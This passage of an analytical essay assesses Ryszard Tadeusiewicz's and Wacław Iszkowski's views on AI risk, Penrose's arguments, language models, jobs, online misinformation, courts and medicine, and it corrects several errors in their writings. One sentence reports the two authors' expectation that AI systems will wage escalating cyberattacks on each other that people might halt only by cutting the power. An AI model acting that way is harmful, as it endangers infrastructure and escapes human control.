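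Tadeusiewicz adds that people should be prudent, but he doesn't say what they should do. He mentions the 23 principles for safe AI from the Asilomar conference, but only to remark that the media were enthusiastic and specialists were sceptical. He dates the conference to November 2016, though it took place in January 2017.

He gave a reason the following year in *Na marginesie dyskusji o sztucznej inteligencji* ("On the margins of the discussion about artificial intelligence"), an article he wrote for *Nauka* with Wacław Iszkowski, a computer engineer from the Polish Information Processing Society. Iszkowski and Tadeusiewicz (2023) argue that current systems flood screens with their output but have no direct influence on decisions or actions until less sensible users with the power to decide start acting on that output uncritically. They stress that such decisions would still be the users'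 own.

Tadeusiewicz reused much of the article in his essay for engineers, which appeared under his name alone, but he left this argument out. It is therefore safer to treat the argument as a joint view.

This reason is weak even by the article's own examples. The two describe how Joanna Stern, a *Wall Street Journal* journalist, made a digital double of herself. They say her colleagues nearly spotted the fake, while her bank's system accepted and carried out the double's instructions. They also expect AI systems to fight each other in escalating cyberattacks that people might be able to stop only by cutting the power. The argument was also about the systems of 2023. Developers have since connected language models to tools that let them run programs, use websites and send messages, so the models can now act without a person having to carry out their answers.

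An open letter of March 2023 asked laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months. In their joint article, Iszkowski and Tadeusiewicz call its contents naive and say they show a lack of sound knowledge about text generators. Of the more than 33,000 signatories, they single out Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. They do not single out Russell, Bengio or John Hopfield, who also signed and whose network, in Hopfield's case, has its own islet on Tadeusiewicz's map.

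### A name that promises too much

Iszkowski and Tadeusiewicz blame part of the confusion on the term "artificial intelligence". They are glad people stopped calling computers "electronic brains", since machines made of valves and switches have little in common with brains. They wish the founders of the field had chosen "electronic intelligence". They write that everybody understands that an artificial heart never fully replaces a human one, but that people read far more into artificial intelligence.

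Names have caused trouble in Poland before. Communist censors opposed *komputer* as a word from the imperialists until Adam Empacher successfully defended it in 1967. Linguists didn't object, because they had found that Poland had *wojska komputowe* ("komput troops") in the 17th and 18th centuries.

How artificial intelligence is defined matters in practice because lawmakers have to say what they are regulating. The two authors complain that the European Parliament's draft definition of June 2023 was so broad that it could cover the temperature control of a building's air conditioning. They had a point, since the final EU law of 2024 narrowed the definition to systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output, which excludes a simple thermostat. They also expect courts to rely on expert witnesses to decide whether a given machine has any artificial intelligence, because there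 is no agreed measure of it.

They worry more about this than about the machines. They think frightened societies may demand laws that are too strict, and that politicians and lawyers are writing those laws without asking computer scientists. But they aren't against all oversight. They criticise the voluntary safety promises that seven American companies made at the White House in July 2023 as more symbolic than substantial, because nobody could enforce them.

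### Penrose and the claim that AI is impossible

Unlike Hawking, who feared that AI would succeed too well, the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that a computer can never have a mind like a human one. Tadeusiewicz criticises both as great physicists who strayed from their field, but in his solo essay he also answers Penrose's arguments.

The first argument relies on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. It states that any consistent system of axioms and mechanical rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements about numbers unprovable within that system. Penrose argues, roughly, that if a mathematician's insight came from a program, F, that never makes mistakes, Gödel's method would yield a statement, G, that F cannot prove. But the mathematician can see that G is true, and so can do something that F can't. Because this works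 for any F, Penrose concludes that no program can match a mathematician.

Tadeusiewicz replies only by asking whether the theorem really rules out AI. He doesn't say where the reasoning goes wrong, though critics of Penrose found a weak point long ago. The mathematician can be sure that G is true only by knowing that F is consistent, and nobody could check this for a program as complicated as a human mind. Human minds also make mistakes, so F may not be consistent. Alan Turing wrote in a 1950 paper, which Tadeusiewicz discusses in the same essay, that machines have limits of this kind but nobody has proved that human minds don't.

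The joint article distinguishes "strong" AI, fully equivalent to human intelligence, from "weak" AI, which solves practical problems, and says that only weak AI matters to engineers like its authors. This distinction provides another answer to Penrose, though the article doesn't use it against him. Even if Penrose were right, his argument wouldn't affect weak AI.

Penrose's second argument is that thinking depends on quantum effects in the brain. Tadeusiewicz objects that quantum mechanics describes the world of elementary particles, while the brain belongs to the large-scale world. This objection is too hasty, because some large objects, such as lasers and superconducting magnets, depend on quantum effects. The physicist Max Tegmark made a stronger objection in 2000, when he calculated that delicate quantum states in the warm, wet brain would break down in less than a trillionth of a second.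 That is far too fast to affect nerve cells, which work in thousandths of a second. Defenders of the theory dispute his figures.

His argument from expertise also does not apply well to Penrose. Tadeusiewicz says people should recognise Penrose's competence in physics, but Penrose trained as a mathematician, and Gödel's theorem is mathematics.

Tadeusiewicz treats two brain researchers, Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman, more gently. In the essay he calls Edelman's work very valuable and warns only against applying it mechanically to AI. The joint article says more bluntly that Edelman's 1972 Nobel Prize, awarded for work on antibodies, does not entitle him to give binding opinions on consciousness or AI. This argument overlooks the decades Edelman later spent studying the brain.

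He writes that he can't settle whether AI exists and can say only that people have always wanted it. He ends the essay by saying that nobody has yet built the thinking machines promised in 1956.

### Parlour games and parrots

In the same essay he makes his sharpest attack on hype, aimed at people who have chatted with ChatGPT, saved a dialogue or two and now pose as experts. He apologises for his frankness and says that one can be "a complete fool" (translated) and still play with ChatGPT.

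Tadeusiewicz compares instant experts on AI to people who played with electricity in 18th-century salons. A host would rub a spinning glass globe to produce a charge and pass it to someone hanging from the ceiling on silk straps. That person would then describe how their hair stood on end, how sparks jumped from their finger and what an "electric kiss" was like. He says they knew as much about electricity as a ChatGPT user knows about AI, and that electricity would never have been any use if people had stopped there. He fears that a flood of instant experts will slow down serious applications of AI.

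It's a good comparison for the self-appointed experts, but the history is more complicated than he suggests, because some of the people who played the electrical games were also doing the research. Stephen Gray, who hung a boy on silk cords, discovered that electricity can travel along a conductor. Georg Matthias Bose, who made the electric kiss famous, was a professor of physics. The games also spread interest in electricity.

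He is much less critical of business forecasts. He opens with large investment figures and repeats a claim by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that AI will affect humanity more than fire or electricity did. He also reports that the World Economic Forum expects AI to create more than 2,025 million jobs by 2097. The Forum's 2020 forecast was 97 million new jobs by 2025, so the two numbers were evidently swapped. The joint article is more careful and questions a forecast of almost 40% annual growth in the AI market, partly because the industry depends on chip factories in Taiwan.

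Tadeusiewicz calls large language models such as ChatGPT (neural networks trained on vast amounts of text to continue text) "stochastic parrots". The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and their co-authors coined the phrase in 2021 to suggest that such a model recombines text by probability without understanding it. Tadeusiewicz doesn't explain it further in the essay, but in the joint article he and Iszkowski write that the systems thoughtlessly repeat fragments of the texts they have analysed, and build an answer by looking for the most probable next element.

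The second half of that is a fair rough description of how a model produces text, but the first half doesn't follow from it. A model can choose one word at a time and still produce a sentence that nobody has written before, just as a chess program can play a new game by choosing one move at a time. On language models, he himself cites a paper by Jason Wei and colleagues about "emergent abilities", tasks that large models can do and smaller ones can't. If models only repeated fragments, it would be hard to see why larger ones should gain new skills.

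### A forerunner from 1978

Tadeusiewicz dismisses ChatGPT in this essay, but he also describes a program he developed with S. Mazoń as a distant prototype of something like it. He says it was the first working Polish system to hold a typed conversation in Polish. The two published "Konwersacja człowieka z maszyną cyfrową w języku naturalnym" ("Conversation between a human and a digital machine in natural language") in the magazine *Informatyka* in 1978, and a second paper followed in 1979.

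He may well be right about "first", though the evidence is his own account. The resemblance is in the task of holding a conversation. Eliza had already done that in English in the 1960s, and no computer of 1978 could have trained a language model. According to the joint article, even OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, had 117 million adjustable parameters. If holding a conversation was serious AI research in 1978, it is hard to see why a program that did it far better in 2023 should be only a toy for people who like novelties.

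### "This is beyond me"

In 2023 Tadeusiewicz called the new situation sudden and unexpected, but to him the new part was that anyone could use ChatGPT. He and Iszkowski called ChatGPT a blind alley that would not stop the development of "real" AI.

Two years later he spoke very differently to Kniaź. He said his early work had led him to think he knew something about AI, until ChatGPT surprised him. He admits "this is beyond me" (translated) about what the GPT models have learned to create since then. In 2011 he had reserved only creativity for the brain. He told Kniaź that in most fields people still create science with the computer's help, but that the centre of gravity is inevitably moving towards creative AI.

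The admission is to his credit, but it weakens his case against Hawking and Musk. In making that case, he assumed that people who build AI know where it is going, yet he says that he didn't know this himself, though he was one of its Polish pioneers.

The parrot claim has also become less plausible. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school mathematicians, and wrote their proofs in ordinary language.

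Iszkowski and Tadeusiewicz's claim that the systems produce repeated fragments of existing text is false, because those proofs solved new problems. A correct proof can't settle whether the models understand what they prove, so someone could still call them parrots in that sense. Tadeusiewicz's cautious remark of 2011, that machines might one day create theories too, has held up much better.

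## What does he say computers and AI do to work, public information and medicine?

In his April 2022 lecture, Tadeusiewicz said that AI posed no direct threat and that the real problem was "growing unemployment" (translated). He called AI an indirect cause of unemployment, because it sets off an "explosion" of automation and robots.

### Work

Unemployment was not growing in Poland when he said this. The official rate had fallen from about 14% in early 2013 to about 5%. He may still be right that unemployment will grow, but the slide describes it as already growing.

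He counts a tax on robots among the "various strange schemes" (translated) for limiting the damage. The slides give only the reasoning behind it, which is that when a machine replaces a worker, the state loses the tax on that worker's earnings and may have to pay them benefits. A tax on the machine would recover some of the money and make firms slower to replace people.

Tadeusiewicz doubts that this is the final answer but doesn't explain why. One good reason for doubt is that officials can count robot arms in a factory but would struggle to tax a program that lets four clerks do the work of five. The economists Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles made a narrower case for the tax in 2022. In their model, a government should tax robots while people who trained for routine jobs are still working, and drop the tax once they retire. A temporary tax like this would cushion one generation,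 which fits his doubt that the tax is the final answer.

Tadeusiewicz has worked on automation himself. AGH lists his work on a robot that plants forests, along with a 2023 conference paper he wrote with six colleagues, "Robotyzacja prac leśnych wyzwaniem dla rynku pracy" ("The robotisation of forest work as a challenge for the labour market").

Tadeusiewicz was more cheerful in October 2023, when he cited the World Economic Forum's jobs forecast but swapped its two figures, giving 85 million as the number of new jobs. The Forum had forecast 97 million new jobs and the loss of 85 million, a net gain of 12 million in the 26 economies it studied. It attributed both changes to a new division of labour between people and machines, of which AI was only a part. Tadeusiewicz left out the losses, though he had warned about job losses the year before.

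He had been more balanced in 2018, in "Wyróżnikiem pracy informatyków są jej doniosłe skutki społeczne" ("What distinguishes the work of IT specialists is its momentous social effects"), a two-page essay for the Polish Information Processing Society. He wrote that some occupations vanish, such as the linotypist, who set newspaper type in hot metal, while others appear, such as the network administrator. Most of the rest change, he wrote, because nearly every worker now has a screen, even in the cab of a tractor.

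By 2025 he expected a more drastic change, telling Kniaź that a revolution in the job market was about to begin. He discussed only her job and his own, to avoid commenting on other people's fields. In journalism, he said, programs began with short match reports for news sites, went on to edit pages and whole issues, and can now write a text of any length on any subject. In the 2018 essay he had remarked that computers did not yet write poems by themselves. At universities, he said, many students would rather "nibble at knowledge" (translated) in AI services than listen to lectures. Students still attend laboratory classes and exercises because attendance is compulsory, but he expects algorithms to replace teachers there too.

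His publishing example is stronger than his university one. A publisher can save money at once by letting a program write match reports. An empty lecture hall shows that students have found another way to learn, but universities still need people to set exams, supervise theses and run laboratories. He also gives no dates or numbers, so nobody can say exactly when his forecast would have failed.

The 2026 evidence only partly supports him. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. So far AI seems to be keeping beginners out more than it is pushing out people with established careers, such as Kniaź and Tadeusiewicz.

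That casts some doubt on another remark in his 2023 essay, that young people want to study AI because it promises them the best future. In an earlier paper, from 2025, the same three economists counted software developers among the most exposed workers. AI specialists may do better, but many computing graduates will look for the jobs in which beginners have fared badly.

These findings are American, and the Polish evidence is thinner. In *AI is coming, czyli swobodne rozważania nad sztuczną inteligencją* ("AI is coming, or free reflections on artificial intelligence"), Piórkowski and Gajer write that language models have shrunk the market for translation and proofreading. This is plausible, but they make the claim in a loose essay and don't measure the effect.

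### Fog and smoke

Tadeusiewicz helped build the Polish internet before he began to criticize it. From 1991 to 1998 he sat on the Committee for Scientific Research, the state body that then ran science policy, and helped find money for the first backbone networks.

He told Kniaź that his 1997 lecture "Smog informacyjny" ("Information smog") divided smog into fog and smoke. Water gives life, but millions of tiny droplets make a fog that blinds people. In the same way, knowledge split into millions of short messages gives only the illusion of knowing. The smoke is falsehood that people deliberately post online to make others do what they don't really want to do, from buying a particular cheese to electing a particular politician.

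The American writer David Shenk used the same image in *Data Smog*, published the same year, but he wrote mainly about too much information. Tadeusiewicz's division of smog into fog and smoke is more useful because the two problems need different treatment. A reader lost in the fog can turn to a good textbook, while a reader facing smoke has to find out who is lying and why. The metaphor was still being studied in 2014, when Szynkiewicz devoted all of *Metafora smogu informacyjnego a procesy informacyjne* ("The metaphor of information smog and information processes") to it.

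Fragments can add up to reliable information, however. Volunteers have built Wikipedia from millions of small contributions, and Iszkowski and Tadeusiewicz accept that most of it is true. They worry about a newer kind of pollution. Language models make mistakes and write very fast, so their errors can spread to websites and Wikipedia, and from there into the next models. They call this "poisoning", though they note that the word more often means false data planted deliberately. The models' errors fit neither half of the 1997 image, because they spread falsehoods without anyone lying.

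They also fear that AI systems will kill Wikipedia and other sites by answering readers directly, so that the sites lose visitors and advertising income. They are wrong about Wikipedia losing advertising income, as their own article shows. Wikipedia carries no advertisements and is funded mainly by donations, although fewer visitors could mean fewer donors.

He wrote *Społeczność Internetu* (2002) because he believed that the internet consists of people as well as technology. While he was rector, AGH also set up a faculty of applied social sciences on his initiative, with the effects of online communities as one of its main subjects. In 2025, he was glad that almost everybody could get online, and he admitted that young people had built a community far beyond what he had imagined while writing the book.

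He was less happy with the spam, the pushy commercial and political advertising, and the companies that run social media. He named seven services, including Google, Facebook and TikTok, and said that their owners clearly pursue their own economic and political aims, not the good of society. The economic aim is plain, since these companies earn their money largely from advertising, but he gave no example of a political one. Trębecki is also disappointed. In *Pułapki cywilizacji informacyjnej, czyli czego nie dadzą nam social media?* ("Traps of the information civilisation, or what will social media not give us?"), he concludes that access to information and open discussion have not produced the well-informed civil society that people hoped for.

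Kniaź then asked whether people were in danger of digital enslavement. Tadeusiewicz agreed that the corporations' influence was growing, but said people were trying hard to bring this enslavement on themselves. He passes people staring at their phones on the street, and everybody on the bus is busy with one. He no longer hears students talking between classes, because each is looking at a laptop.

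This leaves out how the companies design their products. Feeds never end, videos start automatically, notifications draw people back, and programs choose posts partly by how likely they are to hold attention. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song estimated in *Digital Addiction* (2022) that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. People who would like to use their phones less are hardly striving for dependence, though the estimate could lend Tadeusiewicz's view some support, since the weakness is the user's own.

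He also overlooks social pressure. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found in 2023 that American students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while other students stayed on it, but would have paid $28 for everyone to leave together. The silent students in his corridor may each be on a screen because the others are.

### A computer to advise judges

Tadeusiewicz's idea of using AI in court goes back to his 1976 article "The computer as a judge?". In 2023 he described the article as a concept for an intelligent system to advise judges, although its title suggests a computer acting as the judge. If his description is accurate, a human would still have given the verdict.

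Even using a computer as a legal adviser was ambitious for its time. Kurcyusz (1973), in *O elektronicznej informatyce prawniczej słów kilka* ("A few words on electronic legal informatics"), wanted computers used in law because regulations were multiplying and lawyers needed to find the right information quickly. Such a search system only finds a rule, while an adviser has to suggest how the rule applies to the case.

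Polish courts were still a long way from this 45 years later. Kotalczyk (2021), in *Sztuczna inteligencja w służbie polskiego sądu* ("Artificial intelligence in the service of the Polish court"), proposed starting with speech recognition to write the record of online hearings, a chatbot, and a program for drafting cumulative sentences, which combine penalties from separate convictions. Digitising the case files was only a medium-term goal. In the long term, he wanted programs to replace judges' assistants and court referendaries, the officials who handle simpler matters. Judges would keep their jobs, but these staff might lose theirs, so the proposal raises Tadeusiewicz's worry about unemployment again.

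### Four uses in medicine

Tadeusiewicz speaks with more authority on medicine. At a conference in 1974, he and two co-authors presented a way to choose breast cancer therapies using pattern recognition, and his recent joint papers deal with kidney stones, sleep apnoea and heart rhythm. He has long presented the computer as a helper. In *Homo informaticus czyli człowiek w zinformatyzowanym świecie* ("Homo informaticus, or the human being in a computerised world"), a book for school pupils, Sysło (2012) introduces Tadeusiewicz's chapter by describing the computer as the doctor's ally.

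In Radio Kraków's *Superkonwergencja* ("Superconvergence"), he discusses the book of that name by the American futurist Jamie Metzl, about the merging of genetics, biotechnology and AI. He describes four ways in which AI can help doctors:

- It can act as a "magnifying glass" for data about the patient, especially medical images.
- It can gather the signs of an illness and suggest a diagnosis.
- It can support treatment, by reacting at once to danger in intensive care and by helping surgeons who operate with robots and anaesthetists who control the depth of anaesthesia.
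- It can predict how a disease will develop and whether a therapy makes sense for a particular patient, with methods that economists used earlier.

He insists that the doctor must remain responsible for the diagnosis. This rule is easy to apply when AI only makes a suggestion, but harder in intensive care, where some devices react immediately, before a doctor can approve. The doctor can then be responsible only for switching the device on and setting its limits.

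Suggestions can also mislead the person who is supposed to check them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced group rated 82% of the breast scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but fewer than half when it was wrong.

Doctors may lose some of their skill as well. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found growths that can turn into cancer in 28% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22% afterwards. This was not a controlled experiment, so something else may have caused the fall. Still, doctors who bear the responsibility need enough skill of their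 own to overrule the machine.

Tadeusiewicz discusses one of Metzl's examples, a program that detects the first stages of Parkinson's disease from a patient's voice. He calls earlier warning a great opportunity, but adds that medicine often can't prevent such a disease even when AI detects the risk.

He also worries about who will benefit, because science "opens certain gates, but passage through these gates is paid" (translated). He has the same worry about gene editing, which he accepts for well-understood hereditary diseases. He fears that rich families will move on from treating their children to designing them, although nobody knows all the side effects. AI can also lower costs. In a large Swedish trial, Kristina Lång and colleagues reported in 2023 that AI cut radiologists' work in reading breast scans by 44% without finding fewer cancers.

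### What he would do about it

Most of his remedies depend on individuals behaving well. He wants doctors to take responsibility, and he blames phone users for their own dependence. In the lecture on unemployment, he offers no alternative to the robot tax.

In the 2018 essay, Tadeusiewicz applies the same approach to programmers. He writes that a carelessly written program with many users can waste hundreds of person-years. The claim holds up arithmetically, since one second lost per day by each of ten million people adds up to 3.65 billion seconds a year, or about 500 working years of 2,000 hours. He expects talented, well-qualified programmers who take their duties seriously to turn such losses into gains. The essay doesn't mention regulation. He wrote an article called "Kodeks etyczny inżynierów?" ("A code of ethics for engineers?") in 2019.

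AGH also lists a one-page article from 2018, "Wykorzystanie sztucznej inteligencji dla pożytku społecznego – co się za tym kryje?" ("The use of artificial intelligence for social benefit: what is behind it?"). He added the question to an existing phrase, which Szymczak and Wilk (2018), in *Wykorzystywanie sztucznej inteligencji dla pożytku społecznego* ("Using artificial intelligence for social benefit"), give as a free translation of that year's slogan from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency.

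He does want the law to regulate the use of training data. Iszkowski and Tadeusiewicz object that AI companies take years of people's writing and posts without paying for them and lose track of the sources. Journalists, novelists and screenwriters fear that the companies will first collect their work and then replace them. The two remark that a system trained on hundreds of film scripts can produce at least a few "new" ones, and they leave it to lawyers to decide whether that is plagiarism.

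They also write that the companies don't intend to pay anybody. That claim was already too sweeping, because OpenAI had agreed in July 2023 to license part of the Associated Press's archive.

Elsewhere in the article, they fear that frightened societies will demand laws that are too strict. The Polish Information Processing Society worried about the opposite in *Nasza przyszłość z AI* (2023) ("Our future with AI"), asking whether European rules could overcome corporate greed and bureaucracy or would have no real effect. On training data, the EU's 2024 law is closer to what the society feared. It requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the data they used, but not to pay for it.
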